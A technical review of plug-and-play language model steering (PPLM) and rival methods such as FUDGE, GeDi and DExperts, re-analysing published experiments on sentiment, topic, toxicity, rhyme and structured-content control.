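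The sentiment classifier was trained on SST-5, a collection of film reviews with five grades of sentiment. Most of the 15 prefixes, such as "The lake" and "The year is 1910.", had nothing to do with films. For each prefix, every version generated three texts meant to be very positive and three meant to be very negative, which made 90 texts per version. Annotators saw pairs of texts from two different versions, without knowing which was which, and chose the one that better fitted the requested sentiment or answered "both" or "neither". Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The annotators also rated each text's fluency from 1 to 5.

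| Version | Positive | Negative | Both sentiments | Fluency | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 3.7% | 34.8% | 19.3% | 3.54 | 42.1 |
| Reranking only | 28.1% | 54.8% | 41.5% | 3.65 | 44.6 |
| Gradients only | 41.5% | 37.8% | 39.6% | 2.79 | 41.8 |
| Gradients and reranking | 74.8% | 72.6% | 73.7% | 3.29 | 46.6 |

Each text appeared in three pairs, so the 45 texts per sentiment produced 135 verdicts, and the percentages fit this count (3.7% is 5 out of 135). Over both sentiments, reranking alone won 112 of 270 verdicts and gradients alone won 107, nearly a tie. But the gradients lowered fluency by 0.75 points, while reranking did not lower it. Perplexity did not reflect this loss, since the gradients-only texts had the lowest perplexity and the worst fluency. The full system recovered much of the fluency, perhaps because the versions with reranking also discard repetitive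 texts.

Despite the tie, the results differed between the two sentiments. Reranking can only choose among texts that the unsteered model writes. If 3.7% of those texts count as positive, the probability that ten independent attempts include at least one positive text is 1 − 0.963¹⁰, or 31%. Reranking reached 28%, close to that limit, and only the gradients could produce more positive texts to choose from.

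For negative sentiment, ten unsteered attempts would include at least one negative text about 99% of the time, though some prefixes probably lead to negative texts more often than others, which would lower that figure. Reranking succeeded only 55% of the time, so the classifier must often have ranked highest a text that people did not find negative. Gradients alone raised the number of negative verdicts only from 47 to 51, but adding them to reranking raised its success from 55% to 73%. They may have made the negative texts easier for the classifier to recognise, though the experiment can't confirm this.

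Dathathri and colleagues also tested a baseline without gradients, called weighted decoding, which multiplies the probability of each possible next token by the classifier's probability that the text with that token added has the requested sentiment. People found that sentiment in 18.9% of cases, no more than in unsteered text. A likely reason is that averaging dilutes the effect of each new token. Suppose two candidates have token scores of +4 and −4, and the other 19 tokens of the text score zero. The averages are then +0.2 and −0.2, which give probabilities of positive sentiment of 0.55 and 0.45, so the classifier favours the positive token by a factor of only 1.2. In a text of 100 tokens, the factor is 1.04. PPLM avoids this weakness because it normalises its updates.

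### Clickbait and word lists

Gradients did even worse with a third classifier, for clickbait. People recognised clickbait in 36.3% of unsteered texts, 48.9% with reranking, 33.3% with gradients and 60.7% with both. The drop from 36.3% to 33.3% is four verdicts out of 135, so it may be chance, but there is no sign that gradients alone helped. They also lowered fluency from 3.46 to 2.85.

The results were very different for topics, where a word list replaces the trained classifier. Only 11.1% of unsteered texts were on topic, and reranking raised this to just 15.8%. Gradients alone reached 46.9%, and gradients with reranking reached 51.7%, with fluency almost unchanged (3.52, compared with 3.60 for unsteered text). The same method of altering keys and values can therefore work well without reranking. A word list specifies exactly which words to make more likely, whereas the sentiment classifier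 has to score a blend of possible next tokens. The list also isn't trained, so it can't pick up misleading patterns from training data.

### Three judges of success

The percentages so far come from people's ratings. Dathathri and colleagues also used a separate sentiment classifier, trained on IMDB film reviews. It found the requested sentiment in 52.2% of unsteered texts, 62.2% with reranking, 64.4% with gradients and 78.8% with both. The order is nearly the same as in people's ratings, but the range is much narrower. One reason is that people could answer "neither", while the classifier could only label texts positive or negative, so a neutral text had an even chance of counting as a success.

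The two judges disagreed more about other systems. CTRL, the model trained with control codes, got 96.6% from the IMDB classifier and 76.7% from people. Its control code for sentiment produces product reviews, which a classifier trained on reviews should find easy to recognise. A version of GPT-2 fine-tuned with human feedback to write positively got 77.8% from the classifier, almost as much as PPLM. In a direct comparison, people gave it 13.3% and PPLM 84.4%. (The appendix gives 26.7% for the fine-tuned model, so the lower figure may be half of the correct one by mistake.)

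Annotators' judgments of PPLM's texts also depended on which other texts they compared them with. PPLM's success rate was 73.7% when the comparison was with texts from the other three versions, but 61.1% when it was with texts from weighted decoding.

A third way to measure control is to score the output with the steering classifier itself. Madotto and colleagues, who applied PPLM to the chatbot model DialoGPT, published these scores alongside those from external classifiers. PPLM succeeded in 73.3% of replies according to its own classifier and 49.5% according to the external ones. For the small adapters trained to imitate PPLM, the figures were 96.5% and 70.0%. The exact size of the gap is uncertain, because PPLM's published external scores for five separate attributes average 65.3%, which doesn't fit an overall figure of 49.5%. PPLM's own classifier gave a higher success rate than either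 external figure.

We should expect this from any score that a program tries to raise. Suppose a classifier's score is the sum of how positive the text is and how much it resembles a film review, and that these two parts are independent and have equal variance. The best of ten texts scores about 1.54 standard deviations above average, and half of this gain comes from the resemblance to film reviews. Following the gradient can make this problem worse than reranking does, because it isn't limited to texts the model would write by itself. A rising score therefore shows that the optimisation works, but it doesn't measure how much of the rise is due to the attribute being controlled.

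An external classifier measures control better than the steering classifier only if the two make different mistakes. The IMDB classifier was trained on different texts from PPLM's classifier, but both sets of texts were film reviews. In the chatbot study, the external sentiment classifiers were trained on Amazon reviews, while the external topic classifiers were trained on a different part of the news collection used to train the steering classifier.

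Human judgments confirmed the main result of the chatbot study. In 4,200 comparisons, people found that PPLM's replies fitted the requested attribute better than those from weighted decoding or unsteered DialoGPT, with no significant difference in how human the replies seemed. For sport, the success rate measured by the external classifier rose from 27.9% for the unsteered model to 59.2% with PPLM. All of these systems chose the best of ten replies, so PPLM's advantage came from the gradients. The study is therefore better evidence for gradients than the original sentiment experiment.

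Madotto and colleagues read 200 replies from the adapters and found a narrow vocabulary, with "horrible", "terrible" and "worst" in negative replies and "beautiful", "happy" and "wonderful" in positive ones. Business was harder to control than sport, which they thought was because typical business words, such as "car" and "store", are also common in other contexts.

### Toxicity: triggers and ordinary prefixes

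For toxicity, Dathathri and colleagues used gradients without reranking. They prompted the model with adversarial triggers, nonsensical strings of words designed to make GPT-2 write racist text, which they generated with other researchers' published code. For each of ten triggers, volunteers labelled 50 texts written without steering and 50 written with it. Steering reduced the share of toxic texts from 63.6% to 4.6%, and the reduction was highly significant for every trigger.

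The same method did much less for three ordinary one-word prefixes:

| Prefix | Toxic before | Toxic after | Published p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Asians" | 5 of 50 | 3 of 50 | 0.23 |
| "Jews" | 6 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 0.07 |
| "Blacks" | 4 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 0.36 |

The p-value is the probability of a reduction at least this large if steering had no effect. Researchers usually require it to be below 0.05, and none of the three results is. The last p-value seems to be for an increase, since the number of toxic texts rose. For a reduction, it should be about 0.64. The three prefixes combined gave 15 toxic texts before steering and 10 after, with a p-value of about 0.15.

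The samples are too small to show that steering fails on ordinary prefixes. Only a fall from five toxic texts out of 50 to one or zero would have been significant. For triggers, almost any change to the stored keys and values might reduce toxicity, because a trigger exploits a precise sequence of computations in the model. The paper doesn't compare PPLM with random changes of the same size, so it doesn't show whether the toxicity classifier mattered.

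### Larger tests of toxicity

In 2020 and 2021, other researchers tested PPLM on far more prompts. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) collected the beginnings of 100,000 sentences from web pages. A model continues each one for up to 20 tokens, usually 25 times. The Perspective API, a commercial classifier trained on online comments, then estimates the probability that each continuation is toxic. The main measure is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation has an estimated probability of at least 0.5.

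Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, ran the test on GPT-2 Large with a retrained PPLM classifier. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, ran it on a 1.4-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, and Dathathri was one of the researchers. The results for non-toxic prompts were:

| Model | Unsteered | PPLM | An alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2020) | 48% | 17% | 23%, further training on non-toxic text |
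| GPT-2 Large (2021) | 52% | 52% | 13%, DExperts |
| DeepMind's model (2021) | 44% | 25% | 5%, filtering finished texts |

The comparison in the first row favors PPLM. Each continuation took 14 seconds with PPLM and 0.2 seconds without it, so Gehman and colleagues generated only ten per prompt with PPLM instead of 25, which left fewer chances for a toxic one. If every prompt carried the same risk, unsteered GPT-2 would produce at least one toxic continuation in ten attempts for 23% of prompts. Because the risk surely varies between prompts, the figure lies somewhere between 23% and 48%. PPLM's 17% is below this range, so it did reduce toxicity, but possibly by much less than the table suggests.

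In the second row, PPLM reduced the average toxicity of the worst continuation only from 0.527 to 0.520. The updates were changing the text, since the perplexity rose from 25 to 33. The number of attempts can't fully explain the contrast with the first row, because a version of PPLM with no effect would have scored at least 23% there. The model, the classifier and possibly the settings also differed. Since the best settings for PPLM can change several-fold from one model to another, Liu and colleagues may have tested a poorly tuned version.

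Welbl and colleagues compared PPLM with a simple filter that generates up to four texts, stops as soon as a separate classifier labels one harmless, and otherwise keeps the least toxic. The filter did better for toxic prompts as well, with a toxicity rate of 31%, compared with 76% for PPLM and 87% for the unsteered model. The filter used BERT, a full language model fine-tuned to detect toxicity, while PPLM used a linear classifier with an F1 score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect, so the comparison isn't purely between filtering and gradients. Adding PPLM to the filter lowered the toxicity rate for non-toxic prompts from 5% to 3%.

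Automatic toxicity scores become less reliable at such low rates. Welbl and colleagues asked people to rate 300 continuations per method. On average, human and automatic ratings fell together, so the methods did reduce toxicity. But after strong detoxification, most of the texts that the Perspective API scored above 0.75 were not toxic according to the human raters. For one heavily filtered model, 30% of the continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

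As toxic texts become rarer, a larger share of the texts a judge flags are harmless, even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose a judge flags 90% of toxic texts and 2% of harmless ones. If 10% of all texts are toxic, about one in six flagged texts is harmless. If steering reduces toxic texts to 0.5%, about four in five are. Any further improvement in the automatic score then comes mostly from avoiding harmless texts that the judge would flag.

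### Sentiment and style in later comparisons

Liu and colleagues also repeated the sentiment test on a larger scale. They selected web-text prompts for which GPT-2 Large wrote 12 or 13 positive continuations out of 25, and called these prompts neutral. On 500 neutral prompts, steering with PPLM towards positive sentiment raised the share of positive continuations from 50.0% to 52.7%, and steering towards negative sentiment lowered it to 39.1%. When PPLM steered towards positive sentiment on prompts that had led only to negative continuations, 8.7% of the new continuations were positive.

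These small gains came with a large rise in average perplexity, from 29 to 142 for positive steering and to 182 for negative. Liu and colleagues attribute this to occasional texts with extremely high perplexity. One text in a hundred with a perplexity of 11,300 would raise the average from 29 to 142, so most of PPLM's texts may have been readable. Liu and colleagues don't mention reranking. If they used none, their weak result agrees with the gradients-only row of the original experiment.

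Their own method, DExperts, fine-tunes two copies of GPT-2, one on positive and one on negative reviews. At each step, it subtracts the second copy's logits from the first's and adds a multiple of the difference to the original model's logits. On the neutral prompts, this produced 94.5% positive continuations with a perplexity of 46. A classifier trained on SST-5, the source of both systems' training data, again scored the continuations, so the percentage may be too high. But PPLM had the same advantage, and human raters also preferred DExperts. The reviews evidently contained enough information to steer sentiment on unrelated prompts, and PPLM's linear classifier and gradient updates used it poorly.

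Chai, Pryzant and colleagues (2022) tested in *FAST* whether PPLM could improve a model that already had control codes. The three tasks were to write headlines of a given length, sentences with a given purpose in reviews of scientific papers, and search advertisements with a given kind of appeal. Adding PPLM changed the success rate from 78.0% to 76.3% for headlines, from 76.5% to 74.7% for reviews and from 68.1% to 69.3% for advertisements. Only the drop for headlines was clearly larger than the margins of error. Some of that drop may have occurred because the program took the single most likely token at each step with PPLM but searched over five candidate texts at once without it.

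## Properties of order, form and specific content

Sentiment, topic and toxicity can show in any part of a text, so an average has a fair chance of capturing them. Metre, rhyme and a required sequence of parts of speech are harder to capture because they depend on the position of each word. Length and parse trees (the division of sentences into nested phrases) are also harder because they depend on the structure of the whole text. So are properties that require only a single mention, such as the name of a given restaurant.

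PPLM did very badly in two studies that tested it on properties of order, form and specific content. This may be because the top layer does not contain the information, because averaging destroys it, or because steering one token at a time cannot produce the property. Each cause would need a different remedy.

### What an average keeps of order and length

Suppose that each hidden state is the sum of a vector for the word's part of speech (n for a noun, v for a verb) and a vector for its position (p₁ or p₂). A noun followed by a verb then has the average (n + p₁ + v + p₂)/2, and a verb followed by a noun has (v + p₁ + n + p₂)/2, which is the same. No classifier, linear or not, could distinguish the two orders using only the average, unless the states also contained combinations, such as a direction for "verb that follows a noun".

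*Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) makes a similar argument about passages that contain the same function words in a different order. The argument holds strictly only if each word always has the same vector.

Length is easier to recover. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's input vector. If a trace of this reaches the top layer as a number that starts at one and grows by one with each token, its average is 5.5 for a 10-token text and 20.5 for a 40-token text. A linear classifier could estimate length from that average.

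Sentence length can be partly predicted from an average of fixed word vectors, even with no position information. Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, trained classifiers to predict which of eight length ranges a Wikipedia sentence fell into from the average of its word vectors. Accuracy was 45% to 65%, compared with 20% for always choosing the most common range. This works because vectors pointing in different directions partly cancel, so the norm of the average of T unrelated vectors shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T. The classifiers in this study had a hidden layer, but a linear score can't use this effect, because a vector with a smaller norm isn't consistently further along any one direction.

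The same study tested word order by having a classifier predict which of two given words came first in a sentence. Accuracy was 70%, but it fell by only about three points when Adi and colleagues gave the classifier the two words without the sentence average. Most of the success therefore came from general patterns in English word order, such as "the" tending to come early. On shuffled sentences, accuracy fell to chance.

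### Completing Shakespeare's couplets

In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) took the first line of the closing couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets and had several systems write the second. The new line had to rhyme with the first, end a sentence, and have ten syllables with every second one stressed. A program checked these conditions with a pronouncing dictionary and counted a line as a success only if it met all of them.

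| System | Success |
|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 | 0% |
| PPLM | 0% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 21% |
| FUDGE | 44% |
| Shakespeare | 45% |

(Shakespeare's score is low because the checker rejects loose rhymes and old pronunciations, such as "flattery" in two syllables.)

FUDGE uses small recurrent networks that read the text itself and estimate whether the finished line will meet each condition. After a line ending in "fear", it produced "for this shall be the end. That's pretty clear." Without "pretty", the line would still have rhymed but would have been two syllables short.

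For PPLM, Yang and Klein trained predictors of the same three properties on GPT-2's top-layer states. They added a hidden layer to any predictor that needed an extra input, such as the required rhyme sound, so the rhyme predictor was not limited to a linear function. The metre and rhyme predictors were still "very poor", and Yang and Klein suspect that the information is not easy to extract from the top layer.

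Such poor predictors gave PPLM's updates no useful direction, so its score of zero is weak evidence about whether gradients could produce a couplet. The strict test would also miss partial progress. Suppose steering raised the share of rhyming lines from 2% to 20%, while 10% of lines had the right metre and 10% ended a sentence in the right place. If the three properties were independent, only 0.2% of lines would pass, and the most likely result for 154 lines would still be zero.

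In the same paper, PPLM did much better on topics than on couplets. Human judges found 45% of its texts on topic, compared with 74% of FUDGE's. This suggests that the couplets were difficult because of the properties they required, although PPLM used a word list for topics instead of a trained classifier.

### Restaurant reviews with exact requirements

Li and colleagues tested control over specific content with models trained on 50,000 restaurant reviews. Each request named a field and a value, such as "food: Japanese", and a text succeeded if it contained the value. Over 200 requests with 50 texts each, PPLM succeeded 9.9% of the time, FUDGE 69.9% and their own diffusion model 81.2%. They suggest that PPLM suits broad attributes but may not be useful for, say, making a review mention Starbucks.

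Dilution is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because most of the sample reviews have 20 words or fewer, so a single mention makes up at least a twentieth of the average. Steering too strongly can't explain the failures either. A review that repeated "Japanese" ten times would have passed, but in nine texts out of ten the required value never appeared.

PPLM may have had no effect here. Li and colleagues give no figure for the unsteered model, but if each review named one of seven cuisines at random, 14% would name the requested one. They also describe PPLM only as following a classifier, although its word-list version would have been a more natural choice for this task.

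They did not run PPLM on four other tasks, on the grounds that its classifier "lacks positional information". One task was to match a sequence of parts of speech word by word, and another was to match a whole parse tree. The third required a certain type of phrase at a given place, such as a verb phrase from word 7 to word 10. The last required a length within two words of a target. The other systems had these success rates, except that the parse-tree scores are F1 scores:

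| Task | FUDGE | Fine-tuned GPT-2 | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 27.0 | 89.5 | 90.0 |
| Parse tree | 17.9 | 64.8 | 86.0 |
| Phrase at a given place | 54.2 | 26.3 | 93.8 |
| Length | 46.9 | 98.1 | 99.9 |

The omission of PPLM reflects a reasonable expectation that it would fail, but doesn't show that it would. The expectation is strongest for parts of speech, because averaging the hidden states can lose the link between a word's part of speech and its position. It is weakest for length, which may well be recoverable from an average of GPT-2's hidden states.

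FUDGE did badly even though its predictors have access to word order. Li and colleagues attribute its poor results on parts of speech and parse trees to errors early in the text. Once one word is wrong, the predictor gives every continuation a low probability and no longer helps to choose between them. The diffusion model built by Li and colleagues can still adjust the end of a sentence to make up for a mistake near the beginning.

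### Missing information, averaging or generation

The couplet test is mainly evidence about whether the top layer contains the information. Liao and Shi (2026) provide more direct evidence in *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*. They trained linear probes to distinguish 200 rhyming word pairs from 200 non-rhyming pairs, excluding rhymes that share their last three letters. The probes used the last token's state, not an average.

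With the smallest version of GPT-2, accuracy was 61.6% at the top layer and at most 66.2% at the other layers tested, compared with about 50% for random vectors. But the probe reached 63.4% on the input vectors, before any layer had run. The last token's input vector can't depend on the first word of the pair, so the second words alone must partly predict the answer. The top layer scored lower than the input vectors, so there is no evidence that it holds the result of comparing the two sounds. Accuracy was somewhat higher with Llama-3.1-8B, at 72.5% on the input vectors, 79.8% in a lower layer and 74.9% at the top.

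These results support Yang and Klein's explanation for rhyme, although Yang and Klein used a larger version of GPT-2. Metre is less clear. Liao and Shi could predict syllable counts fairly well from GPT-2's top layer, where a linear probe explained 54% of the variation, but metre also depends on stress. Part of the difficulty is that tokens often split words at places unrelated to their syllables. When a word's tokens matched its syllables, most models' states predicted the syllable count better. Newer models may represent sounds more systematically. *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme* (2025) reports consistent linear patterns for vowels in Llama-3.2-1B.

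Neither the couplet test nor the restaurant test isolates the effect of averaging. Yang and Klein do not say how PPLM's predictors combined the states of different tokens, and their comparison changed both the predictors and the steering method. Li and colleagues didn't compare pooling rules. A test that isolated averaging would train two linear classifiers on the same layer and texts, one on the averaged hidden states and one on the last token's, and then steer with each. Agarwal's benchmark compares pooling rules, but scores on its syntactic properties, such as contrast and causation, stayed near chance even for a reference method that searches for the most informative tokens.

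After fine-tuning, GPT-2 still wrote one token at a time, yet it matched parts of speech and length almost as well as the diffusion model, so generating from left to right is not itself the obstacle. Fine-tuning had trained it to choose tokens that suit what must come later. PPLM normally evaluates only one token ahead, and at the third syllable of a line no next token can complete a rhyme that is due at the tenth. Its updates can help there only if the classifier gives higher scores to words that make the later rhyme easier.

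Later work steered output length and the use of single words without task-specific fine-tuning. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) compared hidden states for the same requests with and without an added instruction, such as to be brief. They took the mean difference at the last token of the request and added it to one layer at every position. When asked for a film plot, the model Phi-3 wrote 324 words without steering, 81 at a steering strength of 20, and 23 at a strength of 40.

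The same method made required words appear more often, but each word needed its own vector, computed from 20 examples. Steering was less reliable when each request required the answer to end with a different sentence. Stolfo and colleagues think this is because one vector averaged over many closing sentences can't specify which of them to write.

### A rhyme stored at the line break

Some models hold information about a coming rhyme at one or two positions, so averaging across positions would dilute it. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model the first lines of 1,200 rhyming couplets and let it write the second lines. They trained linear probes on 1,000 of the couplets to predict the rhyming word the model would write, using the hidden state at a single position, and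 tested the probes on the other 200.

Probes at the line break did much better than probes at the first token after it. In Gemma-3, the gap in accuracy grew from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest. In Qwen and Llama, only the largest model in each family had a clear gap. The rhyming word came on average eight tokens after the line break. In ordinary text, a probe for the word eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies, so the models seem to encode this information early specifically for rhymes.

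Averaging could lose much of the information found at a single token. Suppose that token scores are independent and have a standard deviation of 1. At the line break, the mean score is +1 before one rhyme and −1 before another, and at every other token it is 0. A classifier applied only to the line break is right 84% of the time. Applied to the average of 16 tokens, it is right 60% of the time, and with 100 tokens, 54%. The last word of the first line also carries information about the rhyme. If it were as informative as the line break, accuracy with 16 tokens would be 69%. Training might reduce the loss by finding a direction in which the other tokens vary less.

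Ma and Rui also tested whether the models use this information. They ran a model on a first line ending in "fear", copied its hidden state at one position into a run on the same line with "fright" in place of "fear", and checked whether the second line the model wrote now rhymed with "fear". They did this for five pairs of lines, with 20 completions each. In Gemma-3-27B, copying the state at the line break changed the rhyme in up to 63% of completions (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). In the other 13 models, it had almost no effect.

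Those models relied on the last word of the first line instead. Copying the hidden state at that word changed the rhyme in up to 74% of completions for Qwen3-32B and 86% for Llama-3.1-70B. A probe could therefore read the rhyme at the line break in both models, even though the models did not use it there. In Gemma-3-27B, the influence moved from the last word to the line break at around layer 30, and five attention heads (separate attention calculations within a layer) did most of the copying. When Ma and Rui transferred only what these heads had carried from the last word, the rhyme changed in 57% of completions.

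Steering at the right position can also produce a new rhyme. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, took the mean difference in hidden states between lines with different rhymes at a single token and added it at that token alone. Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all 23 models they tested, and in most, the new rhyme appeared about as often as a correct rhyme did without steering. For example, after a line ending in "wing", Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when steered towards words like "light".

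The words before the rhyme had changed as well. To test this more widely, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the final word of the second, then had the models complete the second line without steering. The models chose a word with the new rhyme nearly as often as they recovered the original rhyme from unsteered lines. Steering at one token, the last word before the line break, had therefore influenced the whole second line. The gradient of a mean-pooled score is the same at every state, so it does not single out that token.

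## Judging a text that is not finished

A rhyme exists only once the line is complete, and sentiment can also change late in a text. After "The food is awful, but", a program that steers towards positive reviews could measure how positive the text is so far, or it could estimate the probability that the finished review will be positive. The first score is low, and the second is higher because people often write "but" before mentioning something they liked. After "The food is great, but", the second score is lower than the first.

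PPLM's classifier measures how positive the text is so far. It scores a prefix by averaging the scores of its tokens, so in a prefix that contains "awful" and ends in "but", "awful" lowers the average. The hidden state at "but" may well encode that a compliment is likely to follow, since this would help the model predict the next words. But Dathathri and colleagues trained the classifier on complete sentences, in which any compliment had already appeared and added its own token scores. Using the information at "but" would therefore have done little to improve the classifier's accuracy in training.

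Classifiers that are more flexible than a mean-pooled linear one can do worse on unfinished text. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that a scorer trained only on complete texts can give prefixes any scores, because the training doesn't constrain them. In their extreme example, every prefix scores zero and only the complete text gets its proper score, so the scorer gives no guidance until the last token. A mean-pooled linear classifier is more constrained because it applies the same weights to every token.

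### The exact rule for the next token

Let y be the prefix, v a possible next token and z the rest of the text. By Bayes' rule,

P(v | y, a) = P(v | y) · P(a | y, v) / P(a | y)

The denominator is the same for every v, so P(v | y, a) ∝ P(a | y, v) · P(v | y). Here a is an attribute of the finished text, so P(a | y, v) is an average over all possible endings:

P(a | y, v) = Σ P(z | y, v) · p(a | y, v, z), summed over all z

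*TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) calls this the "expected attribute probability". A classifier for complete texts supplies only the last factor, and there are far too many endings for a program to add them all up.

The rule is exact because, when we multiply it over all the tokens of a text, P(a | y, v) at each step cancels the denominator of the next. This leaves p(x) · p(a|x) / p(a), the formula that PPLM is meant to approximate. The terms do not cancel if a program instead uses the positivity of the text so far.

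Suppose that only three tokens can follow "The food is awful, but", with these invented probabilities:

| Next token | Language model | Positive so far | Positive when finished | Reweighted by "so far" | Reweighted by "when finished" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| filling | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| we | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.30 |

"Filling" is a mildly pleasant word, so it raises the score of the text so far. But a reviewer who writes "filling" here has probably already given the only praise in the review, while one who writes "the" can go on to say "the staff made our evening". For "the", the exact rule multiplies 0.50 by 0.40 and divides by the sum of the three products, 0.33, which gives 0.61. That sum is also the probability that a review with this opening ends up positive.

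*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) proposes scoring a prefix by its best possible ending instead of the average one. This suits a search for the single highest-scoring text. It would work poorly for sampling, because almost any opening has some very positive continuation, so all three tokens would score close to 1.

### Reweighting tokens with a whole-text classifier

PPLM's weighted-decoding baseline puts the whole-text classifier into the next-token rule, as in the "so far" column. It scored 18.9% for sentiment, against 61.1% for PPLM. Its fluency rating was 3.67, slightly above that of unsteered GPT-2, and the IMDB classifier scored both its text and unsteered text at 52.2%. The baseline's text seems to have been normal, with almost no influence from the whole-text classifier.

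This suggests that something is wrong with the reweighting, but it doesn't prove that judging the text so far is the cause. PPLM uses a gradient from the same classifier and also looks only one token ahead, and it had the advantage of choosing from ten texts. Dilution probably explains more of the difference, because it leaves the classifier's probabilities for rival tokens nearly equal. A program could correct for this by raising the probabilities to a power, but that would also magnify the misjudgements. With a power of 3, the "so far" scores in the table make "filling" the most likely token, with a probability of 0.59.

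Reweighting with a linear classifier can work for toxicity. *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (Ko et al., 2024) describes a method that uses a linear boundary in the model's own representations to separate toxic from non-toxic text, then adjusts each next-token choice according to which side of the boundary the current text is on. The method markedly reduced toxicity in GPT-2 Large and two Llama models. Toxicity may be easier to judge before a text is finished because it rarely reverses. A comment that contains a slur will still contain it at the end, whereas a complaint can turn into praise.

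### Training on every prefix

FUDGE estimates P(a | y, v) directly. Yang and Klein turn every prefix of a labelled text into a training example with the finished text's label. If 100 training reviews begin with "The food is awful, but" and 33 of them are positive, the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the classifier gives this prefix a 0.33 probability of becoming a positive review. The classifier thus learns the average over endings without generating any. During generation, FUDGE multiplies the language model's probabilities for the 200 most likely next tokens by the classifier's estimates.

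The estimate is correct only if the endings in the training data resemble those the language model would write. For topics, Yang and Klein ensured this by training on ten million texts from GPT-2 itself. Their classifier predicts whether a given word will appear later in the text, and they combine its predictions for the words on a topic list. With the topic set to space, FUDGE produced a text about "a mysterious ship that would land on Earth". "Ship" was not on the list, but it made "Earth" more likely to follow.

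The measure of success was the number of different words in each text that came from a second, held-out list of related words. The average was 0.22 for unsteered GPT-2, 0.48 for PPLM and 0.59 for FUDGE, and the difference between PPLM and FUDGE was just significant (p = 0.04). At a lower strength, FUDGE matched PPLM with 0.49 and had a lower perplexity (38.6, compared with 43.1). FUDGE generated all 420 texts in 15 minutes, while PPLM took a few hours.

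PPLM used word lists and no reranking in this experiment, so the experiment doesn't test its linear classifier. The experiment does show the value of predicting words further ahead. Another baseline, which gave every listed word a fixed bonus at each step, often got stuck repeating the list, and its fluency rating was 2.50, compared with 4.21 for FUDGE.

The formality experiment did involve a trained PPLM classifier. The task was to translate informal Spanish conversations into more formal English. A separate classifier measured formality, and BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, checked that the meaning survived:

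| System | Formality | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered translation model | 0.41 | 22.03 |
| PPLM | 0.40 | 21.94 |
| FUDGE | 0.48 | 22.18 |

PPLM had no measurable effect, but the task suited it badly. Its classifier uses the translation model's hidden states, which require a Spanish source for every sentence. The formality data was only in English, so Yang and Klein first had to machine-translate it into Spanish. FUDGE's classifier uses the English text directly. FUDGE's gain was modest and often came from corrected punctuation or capitalization.

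### Two language models as a classifier

Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, get a prefix classifier from a language model that can write in two ways. They fine-tuned a 345-million-parameter GPT-2 on film reviews that began with a code for positive or negative. The fine-tuned model gives any prefix y one probability under each code, and if both codes are equally common,

P(positive | y) = P(y | positive) / [P(y | positive) + P(y | negative)]

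P(y | positive) is the combined probability of all positive texts that begin with y. So if the model is accurate, the formula gives the probability that the finished text will be positive, without requiring labeled prefixes.

It is also fast, because two runs, one under each code, give the probabilities needed to classify all 50,257 possible next tokens. An ordinary classifier would need a separate run for each token. Suppose that the two codes are equally likely so far, and that "lovely" has a probability of 0.08 under the positive code and 0.02 under the negative one. Choosing "lovely" then makes the text 80% likely to be positive. Choosing "cinematic", which is common in film reviews of both kinds, would leave the probability at about 50%.

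Krause and colleagues tested this on the openings of 50 book chapters, using it to steer GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Annotators rated how positive the continuations were on a scale from 1 to 5:

| System | Steered to positive | Steered to negative | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 XL | 3.18 | 3.18 | 0.060 |
| PPLM | 3.53 | 2.62 | 3.116 |
| GeDi | 3.65 | 1.98 | 0.095 |

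GeDi was about 33 times as fast as PPLM with ten updates per token. It was slightly better at steering toward positive text, though with only 50 texts and two ratings each, the difference could be chance. It was clearly better at steering toward negative text. Training on film reviews did little harm to the style. Annotators thought 61% of the positive texts resembled film reviews when the fine-tuned model wrote them by itself, compared with 2% when it only guided GPT-2 XL.

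These results don't isolate the benefit of judging the finished text, because GeDi's guide is a whole language model while PPLM's classifier is a single layer. Krause and colleagues also depart from GeDi's formula by dividing the log-probability of the prefix by its length, which they found more robust for texts of different lengths. The evidence for each code then becomes an average over tokens, so each token's effect is again diluted as the text grows. They also raise the classifier's probability to a power greater than 1 and discard low-scoring candidates, which offsets some of this dilution.

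### Training an averaged classifier on prefixes

FUDGE's training method does not depend on its architecture, so PPLM's classifier could arguably use it too. Rashid and colleagues provide some support for this. They trained reward models, networks that learn to score answers higher when people prefer them, on prefixes that were given the label of the full answer. They prove that with unlimited data and a sufficiently expressive model, the scores correctly predict which prefix will lead to the preferred answer.

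The improvement from training on prefixes varied by task. When the scores guided summaries of Reddit posts, the average reward was 1.57 with a scorer trained on full texts and 2.06 with one trained on prefixes. Both used the same method of choosing tokens, and the standard errors were about 0.2. In dialogue there was no clear difference. For translation into German, BLEU was 31.7 without guidance, 29.4 with the full-text scorer and 33.2 with the prefix-trained scorer, though the margins of error were wide.

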